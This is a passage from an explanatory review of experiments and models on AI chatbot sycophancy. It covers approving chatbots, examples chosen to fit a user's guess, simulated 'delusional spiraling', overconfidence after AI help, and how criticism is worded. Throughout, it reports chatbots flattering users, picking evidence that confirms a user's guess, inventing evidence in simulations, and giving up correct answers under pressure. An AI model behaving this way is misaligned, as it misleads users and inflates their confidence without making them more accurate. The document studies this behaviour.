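Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval works partly by narrowing people's attention. In the live chats, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the disapproving one did. This resembles the one-sided facts in Rathje's third experiment, except that here the chatbot usually left out the other person's feelings.

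Participants also preferred the approving replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality. They were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again, and their trust was 6 to 8% higher in its competence and 6 to 9% higher in its integrity.

### Approval compared with disapproval

These experiments compared approval only with disapproval. No group received a neutral reply, and participants gave their ratings only after the reply. A difference of 1.04 points could therefore mean that approval made people feel more in the right, that disapproval made them feel less so, or both. The design doesn't support the claim that approval "increased" people's conviction.

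Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot would have avoided this problem. The approving chatbot was realistic for its time, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations to continue. The disapproving chatbot was less like anything people would normally use.

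It is also unclear which group in the third experiment judged itself more accurately. In the imagined disputes, people who read disapproval ended up closer to the Reddit community's verdict, but the real conflicts had no verdict to compare against. The researchers sought ambiguous cases, in which either side could have had a reasonable argument, and the disapproving chatbot told everybody that they had behaved unjustifiably, including some people who probably hadn't. For example, a woman who didn't invite a friend to dinner because the friend had been cruel to another guest might have apologised after the chat for something she was right to do.

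### An experiment that points the other way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) avoided the problem of the missing baseline. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and what the stock market would do. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

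The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that this sycophancy would push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

Instead, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Suppose, without a chatbot, people inclined to be generous give a stranger $6 on average and people inclined not to be give $2. If a chat changes these averages to $5.50 and $2.30, the gap shrinks from $4 to $3.20. Across all 30 decisions, the gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations.

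On decisions that had a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, whether or not there was a correct answer. Their added confidence was therefore at least partly justified on the decisions with correct answers, but there was no way to check whether it was justified on the others.

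The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user. It brought people together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but did not push them significantly further apart than no chat.

In the political experiments, default GPT-4o did not make people's attitudes significantly more extreme either, so these results conflict with them less than they seem to. In both studies, what the chatbot told people seems to have mattered more than its tone. Rathje's sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme when they supplied one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still mentioned the opposing side, and people moved further from their first leaning when it gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Time spent chatting made no apparent difference.

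But a chatbot can correct someone's mistaken idea about the stock market with facts the person didn't have, while it has only the team leader's own account to go on when asked whether she is a good listener. The benefits that Conlon and Schwardmann found therefore may not carry over to assessments of people, at least when the user supplies all the evidence.

### Earned and unearned praise

These findings don't show that praise is harmful in itself. Cheng's experiments with imagined disputes couldn't have shown a benefit from approval, because the researchers chose only disputes in which most people thought the user was wrong. A fairer test would include people who blame themselves for something that wasn't their fault. If someone feels guilty about refusing to lend money to a brother who gambles, "You did what was right for you" may be kind and correct.

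Praise can also be useful when it corrects a low opinion. The accountant might abandon a good story because she underrates it, and higher self-efficacy may help her finish it. That effect is uncertain, though, because the positive feedback in *Well Done!* raised people's self-efficacy but not their overall performance.

Whether praise is earned depends on whether the work would have received it anyway. Suppose 100 people each submit a story, and half of the stories are good. Two chatbots both praise 45 of the 50 good stories. The first also praises 40 of the weak ones, and the second only 10. These numbers are invented:

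| Chatbot | Good stories praised | Weak stories praised | Share of praised stories that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| Selective | 45 | 10 | 82% |

Before a writer submits her story, there is a 50% chance that it is good. Praise from the generous chatbot raises this to 53%, so she learns almost nothing from it, while praise from the selective chatbot raises it to 82%. The two chatbots might use the same words, and she might feel equally pleased by either.

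Unearned praise makes praise less useful even to people who deserve it. When a chatbot is generous with compliments, a good writer can't distinguish hers from the ones weak writers get. If she knows how generous it is, she has no more reason for confidence than before, and if she doesn't, she may become more confident but be right only by luck.

Conlon and Schwardmann looked for evidence that flattery and validation help people accept critical information, and found none. This weakens a common defence of flattery, that it makes criticism easier to accept, which teachers sometimes assume when they begin with a compliment. However, the participants were making decisions and had little reason to feel hurt. Someone reading criticism of their own story might need the compliment more.

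People's liking for praise also has limits. Participants in Rathje's experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, and Cheng's participants preferred approval to disapproval. But when Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, participants found the latter less useful and less enjoyable. They also seemed slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker. People may prefer a friendly chatbot to a hostile one without wanting it to flatter them more than it already does.

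### Whether users notice flattery

Users who notice flattery can allow for it, but many don't seem to notice it. When Rathje and colleagues asked participants how biased the chatbots were, people saw the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side. This would make sense if people judge bias by how far a view is from their own. Someone who is sure that gun control works, for example, would see a chatbot that lists the evidence for it as stating facts.

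Cheng and colleagues similarly found that, in what people wrote after their conversations, about 7% of those who had talked to the approving chatbot described it, unprompted, as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective. Flattery therefore seems to influence people most when they mistake it for a neutral opinion.

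*Technological folie à deux*, a review of chatbots and mental health, likewise concludes that users typically underestimate sycophantic bias. It argues that habits learned from talking to other people can mislead them here. A friend's confidence is usually informative because friends are often less sure when they know less, but a chatbot can sound equally fluent and confident whether or not it is right.

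Warning users about sycophancy may not reduce its influence. Cheng's participants trusted advice less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used the same measures of feeling in the right and willingness to make amends. As the title indicates, labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

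Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic, arguing that people who expect flattery can discount it. If a friend calls every meal delicious, for example, fainter praise suggests that the meal was bad. Users can likewise learn from a chatbot that is about as sycophantic as they expect. Two of their results support this. A chatbot made more sycophantic than usual did less to draw people away from their first leaning. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from that leaning than less frequent users did, perhaps because they had learned how much to discount. But frequent users may differ in other ways, so experience may not be the reason.

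People could be making this allowance without being able to report it, which would explain why researchers don't find it when they ask about bias. But people can only learn how much to subtract if they sometimes find out that the chatbot was wrong. Someone who asks it about the stock market will eventually see what the market did. The accountant has only shown it her own stories, so she has never seen what it says about a bad one.

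## How agreement raises confidence without improving accuracy

### What a compliment is worth

Suppose the accountant who writes short stories gives even odds that her latest one is good. She thinks a chatbot would praise it 80% of the time if it is good and 30% of the time if it is not. When the chatbot praises the story, Bayes's rule tells her how far to change her mind:

odds after praise = odds before praise × (chance of praise if good ÷ chance of praise if not good)

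Her odds rise from even to 8 to 3, a 73% chance that the story is good. If she asks again in two new conversations and gets a compliment each time, she multiplies her odds by 8/3 twice more.

| Compliments | Her belief that the story is good | Warranted belief if the chatbot praises everything equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

Her arithmetic is correct, but she may be wrong to assume that the chatbot praises good stories more often than bad ones. If it praises both equally often, the ratio is 1, and no number of compliments should change her odds. If many writers started with her odds and reasoned as she did, they would end up 95% sure but only half would be right, so they would be overprecise by 45 percentage points.

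Three compliments on one story are weaker evidence than the table suggests, even when the chatbot is selective. The calculation treats them as independent opinions, but a chatbot that has misjudged a story once will probably misjudge it again. If its three verdicts would always match, they count as one, and her confidence should rise only to 73%.

Users who know how freely a chatbot gives compliments can ignore them, but its reasons and examples are harder to dismiss because each may be true.

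### Examples chosen to fit a guess

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton analyse a sycophantic chatbot that misleads people only through its choice of examples. A user tells the chatbot their guess about how something works. The chatbot then gives examples that would be typical if the guess were right, whereas an unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and give examples as they occur in the world. The user doesn't know that their guess affected the choice of examples and treats the examples as ordinary evidence.

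Suppose 100 writers are all better at plot than at dialogue, but none of them knows this, and each thinks they are equally likely to be better at either one. If a writer is better at plot, 80% of their best passages stand out for plot and 20% for dialogue. If a writer is better at dialogue, the percentages are reversed. A chatbot shows each writer one of their best passages.

If the chatbot picks passages at random for 100 writers whose strength is plot, 80 of them see a plot passage and become 80% sure that plot is their strength. The other 20 see a dialogue passage and become 80% sure, wrongly, that their strength is dialogue.

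The sycophantic chatbot first asks the writers what they think. Fifty say plot and 50 say dialogue. It then picks passages as though each guess were right, so in each group 40 writers see a passage that fits their guess and 10 see one that doesn't. In total, 50 writers see a plot passage and 50 see a dialogue passage.

| How the chatbot picks passages | 80% sure of the right answer | 80% sure of the wrong answer | Average belief in the right answer |
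|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the writer's best | 80 writers | 20 writers | 68% |
| To fit the writer's guess | 50 writers | 50 writers | 50% |

Both chatbots make every writer 80% sure of an answer. With random passages, 80% of the writers are right, so their confidence matches their accuracy. Only half are right when the passages fit their guesses, and the group knows no more than before.

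Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of possible answers and any number of rounds, provided that people state each guess in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The chatbot's examples then appear, on average, in the proportions that people already expected, so gains in some people's belief in the truth are offset by equal losses in other people's. But someone who sticks to one guess and keeps getting examples that fit it becomes steadily surer of it. This happens even if they don't want the guess to be true, as long as they believe that the chatbot is giving them a fair sample.

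### The number puzzle

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. A natural guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it cannot show that the guess is too narrow. The sequence 2-8-14 can, because it fits only the real rule.

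Participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, they saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the chatbot chose the next two sequences. The researchers gave it one of five sets of instructions:

- Random: present even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the participant guessed.
- Disconfirming: present sequences that fit the rule but contradict the participant's guess.
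- Confirming: present sequences that fit both the rule and the guess.
- Agreeable: validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically, with no instruction about which sequences to choose.
- Default: run the game, with no further instruction.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | shown only in a chart |
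| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who played with the default chatbot became slightly more confident, but only about 6% of them found the rule. People who saw random sequences found it five times as often and lost most of their confidence. For most of them, the lower confidence was better justified, since seven in ten still had the wrong rule.

Compliments do not seem to have made people less likely to find the rule. People who used the agreeable chatbot, which was instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, found it about twice as often as those who used the default chatbot, but so few in either group found it that the difference may be due to chance. The choice of sequences seems to have mattered more than the compliments, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

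The difference in discovery rates between random sequences and the default chatbot is the firmest result. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The default chatbot's rate was significantly lower than the disconfirming chatbot's only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in just the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, so a chatbot with three times the default's discovery rate could count as equivalent to it.

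More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who dropped out were the ones who were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 16% of the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still four times the default's.

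A more important limit is that every participant got new sequences from a chatbot. Nobody had to make a final guess from 2-4-6 alone, so the experiment cannot show that the default chatbot made people worse at finding the rule than having no chatbot. The theory predicts that they make no progress, not that they get worse.

The default chatbot may not have produced its sequences to please the user. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons for them, including that models learn to agree from users' ratings and that they tend to produce text that continues coherently from what came before. For example, 8-10-12 is an obvious continuation of 2-4-6. The effect on the participant is the same whatever the reason.

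### How a perfect reasoner can become sure of a falsehood

In Batista and Griffiths's analysis, the group's average belief does not change while individuals' beliefs move apart. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how far an individual's beliefs can move. They wanted to explain cases in which people ended long conversations with a chatbot convinced of outlandish ideas.

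In the simulation, a user tries to settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure of either answer. In each round she states an opinion at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then privately receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it passes on one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. She updates her belief by Bayes's rule as if every reply were impartial.

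One reply raises her confidence in an answer from 50% to 60%. Once the replies in favour of that answer outnumber those against it by 12, she is more than 99% sure of it. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as her becoming 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, they happened in half of the conversations, because the user became convinced of whichever answer she leaned towards early on. Even one sycophantic reply in ten made spirals significantly more common. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of what the user said, caused fewer spirals because it didn't create a feedback loop in which her opinion shaped the reply, which then shaped the opinion she stated next.

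Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the number of spirals but did not eliminate them. When an impartial chatbot picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random, that piece supports the false answer 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can choose a piece that supports the false answer whenever at least one of the two does, which happens 64% of the time. The user thinks the evidence was chosen at random, so she gives it more weight than it deserves.

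The "ideal Bayesians" in the title calculate perfectly but start from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation goes on. She spiralled much less often, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the proportion was higher, she tended to notice the sycophancy and stop trusting the replies. She found the sycophancy harder to notice when the chatbot used only true facts.

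When such a user becomes 99% sure of something, she is wrong only about once in a hundred times. This is because her picture of the chatbot is correct apart from its level of sycophancy, and she is well calibrated on average across the levels she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a tiny increase matters when a billion people use chatbots. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than the one about the user who suspects nothing.

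The simulation shows that a spiral can happen without irrationality, but not how often it happens to people. It assumes that fresh evidence never runs out and that the user hears from nobody else. A team leader who asks a chatbot whether she is a good listener has only so many stories to tell, and her colleagues' reactions may contradict what it tells her. But real people, unlike an ideal reasoner, may count the same story twice when a chatbot rewords it.

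### Sycophantic advice that improved decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice drew people with opposite leanings closer together and made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Under these models, the advice should have pushed people further towards their first leaning, which suggests that the models don't describe most conversations with chatbots.

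The result is unlikely to be a quirk of the chatbot or the tasks. The suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the user was leaning, so it could have tailored its answers to please them. The two sides moved closer together in 25 of the 30 decisions, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. They moved apart at that level of significance in one decision, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between decisions with a correct answer and those without.

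The researchers also sent the opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chatbots in September 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot.

The size of the effect depends on how Conlon and Schwardmann measured it. Three of the decisions offered only two options. Someone who has already chosen the option they lean towards can't move further in that direction, so almost any change brings the two sides together. When the researchers measured people's certainty instead of their choices for these three decisions, the gap between the sides shrank by 0.13 standard deviations instead of 0.22, which was still clearly different from zero.

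They explain the result with a model in which users expect some flattery and subtract it. Suppose two people are guessing what mark a friend's essay will get. One guesses 7 out of 10 and the other guesses 5. The chatbot has read the essay and estimates 6, but it shifts its answer towards each person's guess. Each person corrects for the shift they expect, then settles halfway between their own guess and the corrected answer.

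| | Told the person who thinks 7 | Told the person who thinks 5 | Their guesses afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot shades by 1, users expect 1 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 and 5.5 | 1 |
| Chatbot shades by 2, users expect 1 | 8 | 4 | 7 and 5 | 2 |
| Chatbot shades by 1, users expect none | 7 | 5 | 7 and 5 | 2 |

Users who expect the right amount of flattery can correct for it and recover the honest estimate, which brings their views closer together. If the chatbot flatters them more than they expect, they keep their original views. This fits the experiment, in which people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot made about the same choices as they would have without a chat.

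In this model, every reply also makes people more confident, because they count it as evidence regardless of its content. The two people who stay at 7 and 5 therefore become more confident in guesses that have not improved.

The model also applies only if the chatbot has information the user lacks. Here the chatbot had read the essay, but in an interview it has only the user's account. A user who discounts the flattery may then be left with little more than their own opinion.

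### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In both the number puzzle and the decision experiment, an ordinary chatbot made people more confident. Decisions with a correct answer also improved, but almost nobody solved the puzzle.

The chatbots in the puzzle and the decision experiment gave people different kinds of information. In the puzzle, participants had only the numbers, and they couldn't learn what was wrong with a guess from a sequence that fit it. In the decision experiment, 38% of the points that the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning or differed from it. That chatbot could also state facts, and sometimes came close to the correct number. Conlon and Schwardmann compared three features of the conversations. The balance of arguments was most closely linked to how far people moved and flattering language least, although these are correlations within the experiment.

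The two studies also used different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used a chatbot to people who didn't, while Batista and Griffiths compared chatbots that chose different examples. Both sets of results could be correct if a default chatbot is better than no chatbot but much worse than an unbiased sample.

Measuring only people's choices can miss a change in their certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how sure they were that the best decision lay on the side they had first favoured. The ordinary chatbot did not push the two sides apart on this measure, but the more sycophantic one did, by 0.12 standard deviations, without pushing their choices apart. Someone might invest the same $600 as before but feel surer that investing more than half was right.

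Comparing the more sycophantic chatbot with the ordinary one comes closest to a direct test of the effect of extra agreement. On decisions without a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty by about 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary chatbot. On decisions with a correct answer, the two raised certainty by similar amounts. The ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, with or without adjustments for differences between people and tasks. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced them by 0.10 without these adjustments but by only 0.04 with them, which is too little to distinguish from chance. These results fit the theory that extra agreement raises confidence without improving accuracy, but they are only suggestive because the two chatbots' effects on errors did not differ significantly.

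Neither experiment asked people about themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann say that agreement may do more to confirm people's existing views when a decision is tied to their identity, and few questions are more closely tied to identity than whether one is talented or kind. An assessment of a user is also partly like the puzzle, because the chatbot chooses which of the user's stories to mention and the user may not notice which it leaves out. It is more like the decision experiment when the user shares their work, because the chatbot can then point out something specific that they can check, such as a plot hole.

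### Overestimating work done with AI

People can also become overconfident about work they have done with a chatbot's help, even if the chatbot never comments on them. They may judge their own ability correctly but overestimate the chatbot's, whereas people who believe unearned praise overestimate their own.

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), also titled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, reports two studies. In the first, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They had to send ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least one message about each problem, and afterwards estimated how many they had solved. The second study repeated the first with 452 people, about half of whom worked without AI, and offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

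| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

In the second study, AI improved people's scores by 3.6 points, and their estimates rose by about as much. People overestimated their scores by nearly four points whether or not they had used AI. On these figures, the headline of Aalto University's announcement of the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is misleading. The result is still disappointing, because the bonus gave people a reason to be careful.

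Participants' confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. In the first study, they were on average 82% confident in correct answers and 77% confident in wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, choosing the one they were more confident in would find the right answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many had little basis for judging their answers, since 59% described relying heavily on the chatbot, often by copying in the question and accepting its answer. Participants who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

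Much of the error may have come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants in the first study thought it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65. Before seeing the problems, they had already predicted that they would solve 16.0 with AI, and working through them raised that estimate by only half a point.

The first study also asked people how many problems they could have solved without AI. Their average answer was 11.64 before the task and 11.61 after it. They overrated how well they had done with ChatGPT, but this did not raise their opinion of their own unaided ability. Both estimates were probably too high, since 3,543 people in an earlier study averaged 9.45 on the same problems without help.

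That could change when it is harder to tell who did what. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people normally judge their competence partly by what they produce, and that AI breaks this link because a novice can now produce work that looks like an expert's. A logic problem has one answer, and participants knew whether they had copied it. But if the accountant revises a story with a chatbot over several evenings, she may find it much harder to say which of the good sentences are hers.

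People do not always overestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants predicted their scores on a final test. Their predictions could be off by at most six points in either direction. On average, all five groups underestimated their scores, by 0.93 points in the group without AI and by 0.53 to 0.68 points in the four groups with it. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Whether people overrate their work may depend more on how hard the task is than on whether a chatbot helped. This could explain the contrast with the logic problems, since Moore and Healy found that people overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and slightly underestimated them on easy ones.

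## How the wording and source of criticism change people's responses

Unearned praise can make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. Criticism could correct this, but only if people use it instead of taking offence, giving up or deciding that the critic is wrong. Several experiments have tested whether the wording of criticism affects how people respond, but fewer have tested whether it matters that the critic is an AI.

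### Criticism of the work and criticism of the person

In 1996, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi reviewed decades of research comparing people who received feedback on a task with people who did not. Across 607 comparisons, feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people did worse with feedback than without it. Whether the feedback was favorable or unfavorable did not explain why it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

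Kluger and DeNisi argue that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs people's attention. Feedback shows people a gap between their performance and some standard. They can close the gap by changing how they work, but they can also lower the standard, reject the feedback or abandon the task. Feedback helps them change how they work when it keeps their attention on the task. If it turns their attention to themselves, they have less attention for the task, and the feelings it provokes interfere with their work.

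The review's figures fit this account. The average effect on performance was 0.47 when feedback posed little threat to self-esteem and 0.08 when it posed a serious one. Feedback that included praise also improved performance less than feedback without it (0.09 versus 0.34), perhaps because praise such as "you're talented" also draws attention to the self. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the threat or the praise.

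Suppose someone asks a chatbot to judge an essay claiming that remote staff do less work. If the chatbot replies, "Your argument lacks evidence," the writer can meet that standard by finding a source or softening the claim. If it replies, "You are a careless thinker," it points to nothing in the essay, and no single edit can make the writer a careful thinker. The easiest way to close the gap between the feedback and the standard is then to dismiss the critic. Kluger and DeNisi's theory therefore predicts that the comment on the argument will lead to more revision and the comment on the writer to more rejection, even if the same missing evidence prompted both.

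A fair test would need to give two groups of writers the same information, because "lacks evidence" is also more informative than an insult. One group could read "The second paragraph gives no evidence that remote staff do less work." The other could read "You are a careless thinker," followed by the same sentence. If the second group revised less, the insult would be the likely reason.

When users ask a chatbot to list their weaknesses, they invite criticism of the person, which the theory predicts will help them less. The chatbot can reduce this problem by describing behaviour. The team leader who thinks she listens well may reject "You are a poor listener." She could more easily check "In two of your three stories, you gave advice before the other person had finished", and she would know what to change at her next meeting.

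Some chatbot flattery may have begun as a response to how users took criticism of themselves, though this rests on one person's account. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained a chatbot to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

### A positive summary after harsh criticism

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that flattery helps people accept critical information, but their experiment did not involve criticism of participants' own work. In *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment that tested a similar idea on people whose own work was criticized.

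The researchers asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a job creating social media content. Three to seven days later, each participant received 150 to 200 words of criticism written by GPT-4 and revised the letter. The researchers had told GPT-4 to be a strict reviewer and use a harsh tone, because it would otherwise have been too positive. About half of the participants also received a 50-word summary after the criticism that put the same points in a positive light. One summary began by calling the letter "a promising foundation". The researchers also told each participant that the letter had scored either 2 or 4 out of 5, a score they assigned at random.

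| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Criticism only | Criticism and positive summary |
|---|---|---|
| How positive the feedback seemed | 3.92 | 4.74 |
| Fairness of the feedback | 5.45 | 6.17 |
| Fairness of the reviewer | 5.15 | 5.80 |
| Autonomy (feeling free to revise in one's own way) | 4.41 | 4.98 |
| Competence (feeling capable while revising) | 4.39 | 5.02 |
| Own effort and quality of revision | 5.15 | 5.62 |

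All of these differences were statistically significant. However, when the feedback came with a summary, participants did not find it more useful or the reviewer more expert.

The summary did not significantly protect people's self-efficacy either. Their belief that they could write a good cover letter tended to fall in every group, whichever score they saw. This is consistent with the higher ratings for competence because the two measures covered different things. People can feel capable while they revise and still think less of their skills than they did before the criticism. The experiment cannot show how much of the fall the criticism caused, because everyone received some.

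Two raters who did not know the purpose of the study scored the revised letters from 4 to 20. The averages for the four groups ranged from 12.87 to 13.45, with no significant differences. People who read the summary thought better of their revisions, but the raters did not score them significantly higher. This does not prove that they overestimated their work, because the self-rating combined effort, quality and confidence, and the raters used a different scale. About 29% of participants also said they had used generative AI while writing, which may have made the letters more alike.

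By contrast, people who saw an invented score of 2 changed more of their letter than people who saw a 4. The similarity between their first and final drafts averaged 0.81, compared with 0.87 for people who saw a 4, where 1 means that both drafts use the same words in the same proportions. People who saw a 2 also found the feedback more negative. Despite the extra changes, their letters did not turn out measurably better either.

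People may have found the criticism fairer because the summary suggested improvements, rather than because it was kind. In one published example, the criticism is about an outdated greeting and a missing introduction. The summary encourages the applicant, but also suggests addressing the hiring manager personally and adding specific achievements. One participant who received a summary was grateful that the feedback offered possible solutions and did not just point out faults. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a summary that only encourages with one that gives the same suggestions in a flat tone.

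### Chatbots that challenge their users

People may also judge a chatbot harshly for disagreeing with them, however politely it does so. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They instructed two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the default version no such instructions.

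In the first of two studies, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the chatbots: stronger social media moderation, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The objective chatbot also scored lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26).

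The default chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the two sycophantic ones. People seem to have rated the objective chatbot lower without rewarding the others for extra flattery. This may be because the default was already sycophantic. On one set of test questions, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would have done so about half the time.

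In the second study, another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person got feedback from one of the chatbots at least twice per email and then revised the email themselves. A separate AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had commented on them.

The table combines results from both studies with a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

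| Chatbot | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions after which confidence fell | Average words added to email | Average gain in email grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 3.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

The objective chatbot was by far the most reliable when a user insisted on something false, but its feedback did not lead to significantly better emails. People who used it added more words than people who used the other chatbots, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the mildly sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain suggest that the emails may have been too easy to write for a difference in quality to show.

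The objective chatbot may also have been too kind to people about their own writing. In another test, the researchers compared its feedback on the same texts with and without the words "I wrote". When one piece of feedback was more positive than the other, it was the one for the "I wrote" version 64% of the time. An unbiased critic would score 50%, and the other three chatbots scored about 80%, so the instruction to be objective reduced the flattery but did not remove it.

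Participants' confidence in their opinions fell more often after discussions with the objective chatbot than with the default one, but the evidence for differences among the four chatbots became borderline once Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ significantly between chatbots. The proposals have no correct answer, so nobody can check whether the participants who became less confident were right to.

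People may have given the chatbot a low rating for respect because they dislike disagreement itself, or because they dislike the way this chatbot expressed it. Naveed and Fain cannot tell which, because their instructions changed both. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that distinguishes what a chatbot says from how it says it. The researchers adjust both how far the chatbot moves its answer towards the user's belief and how much it flatters and reassures. If people resented gently worded disagreement as much as blunt disagreement, making the chatbot more polite would not close the gap in approval.

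*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post by Lee (2026), describes another experiment, by Hall and Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem that mattered to them with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a default one. People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer answers and explained their thoughts more fully. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

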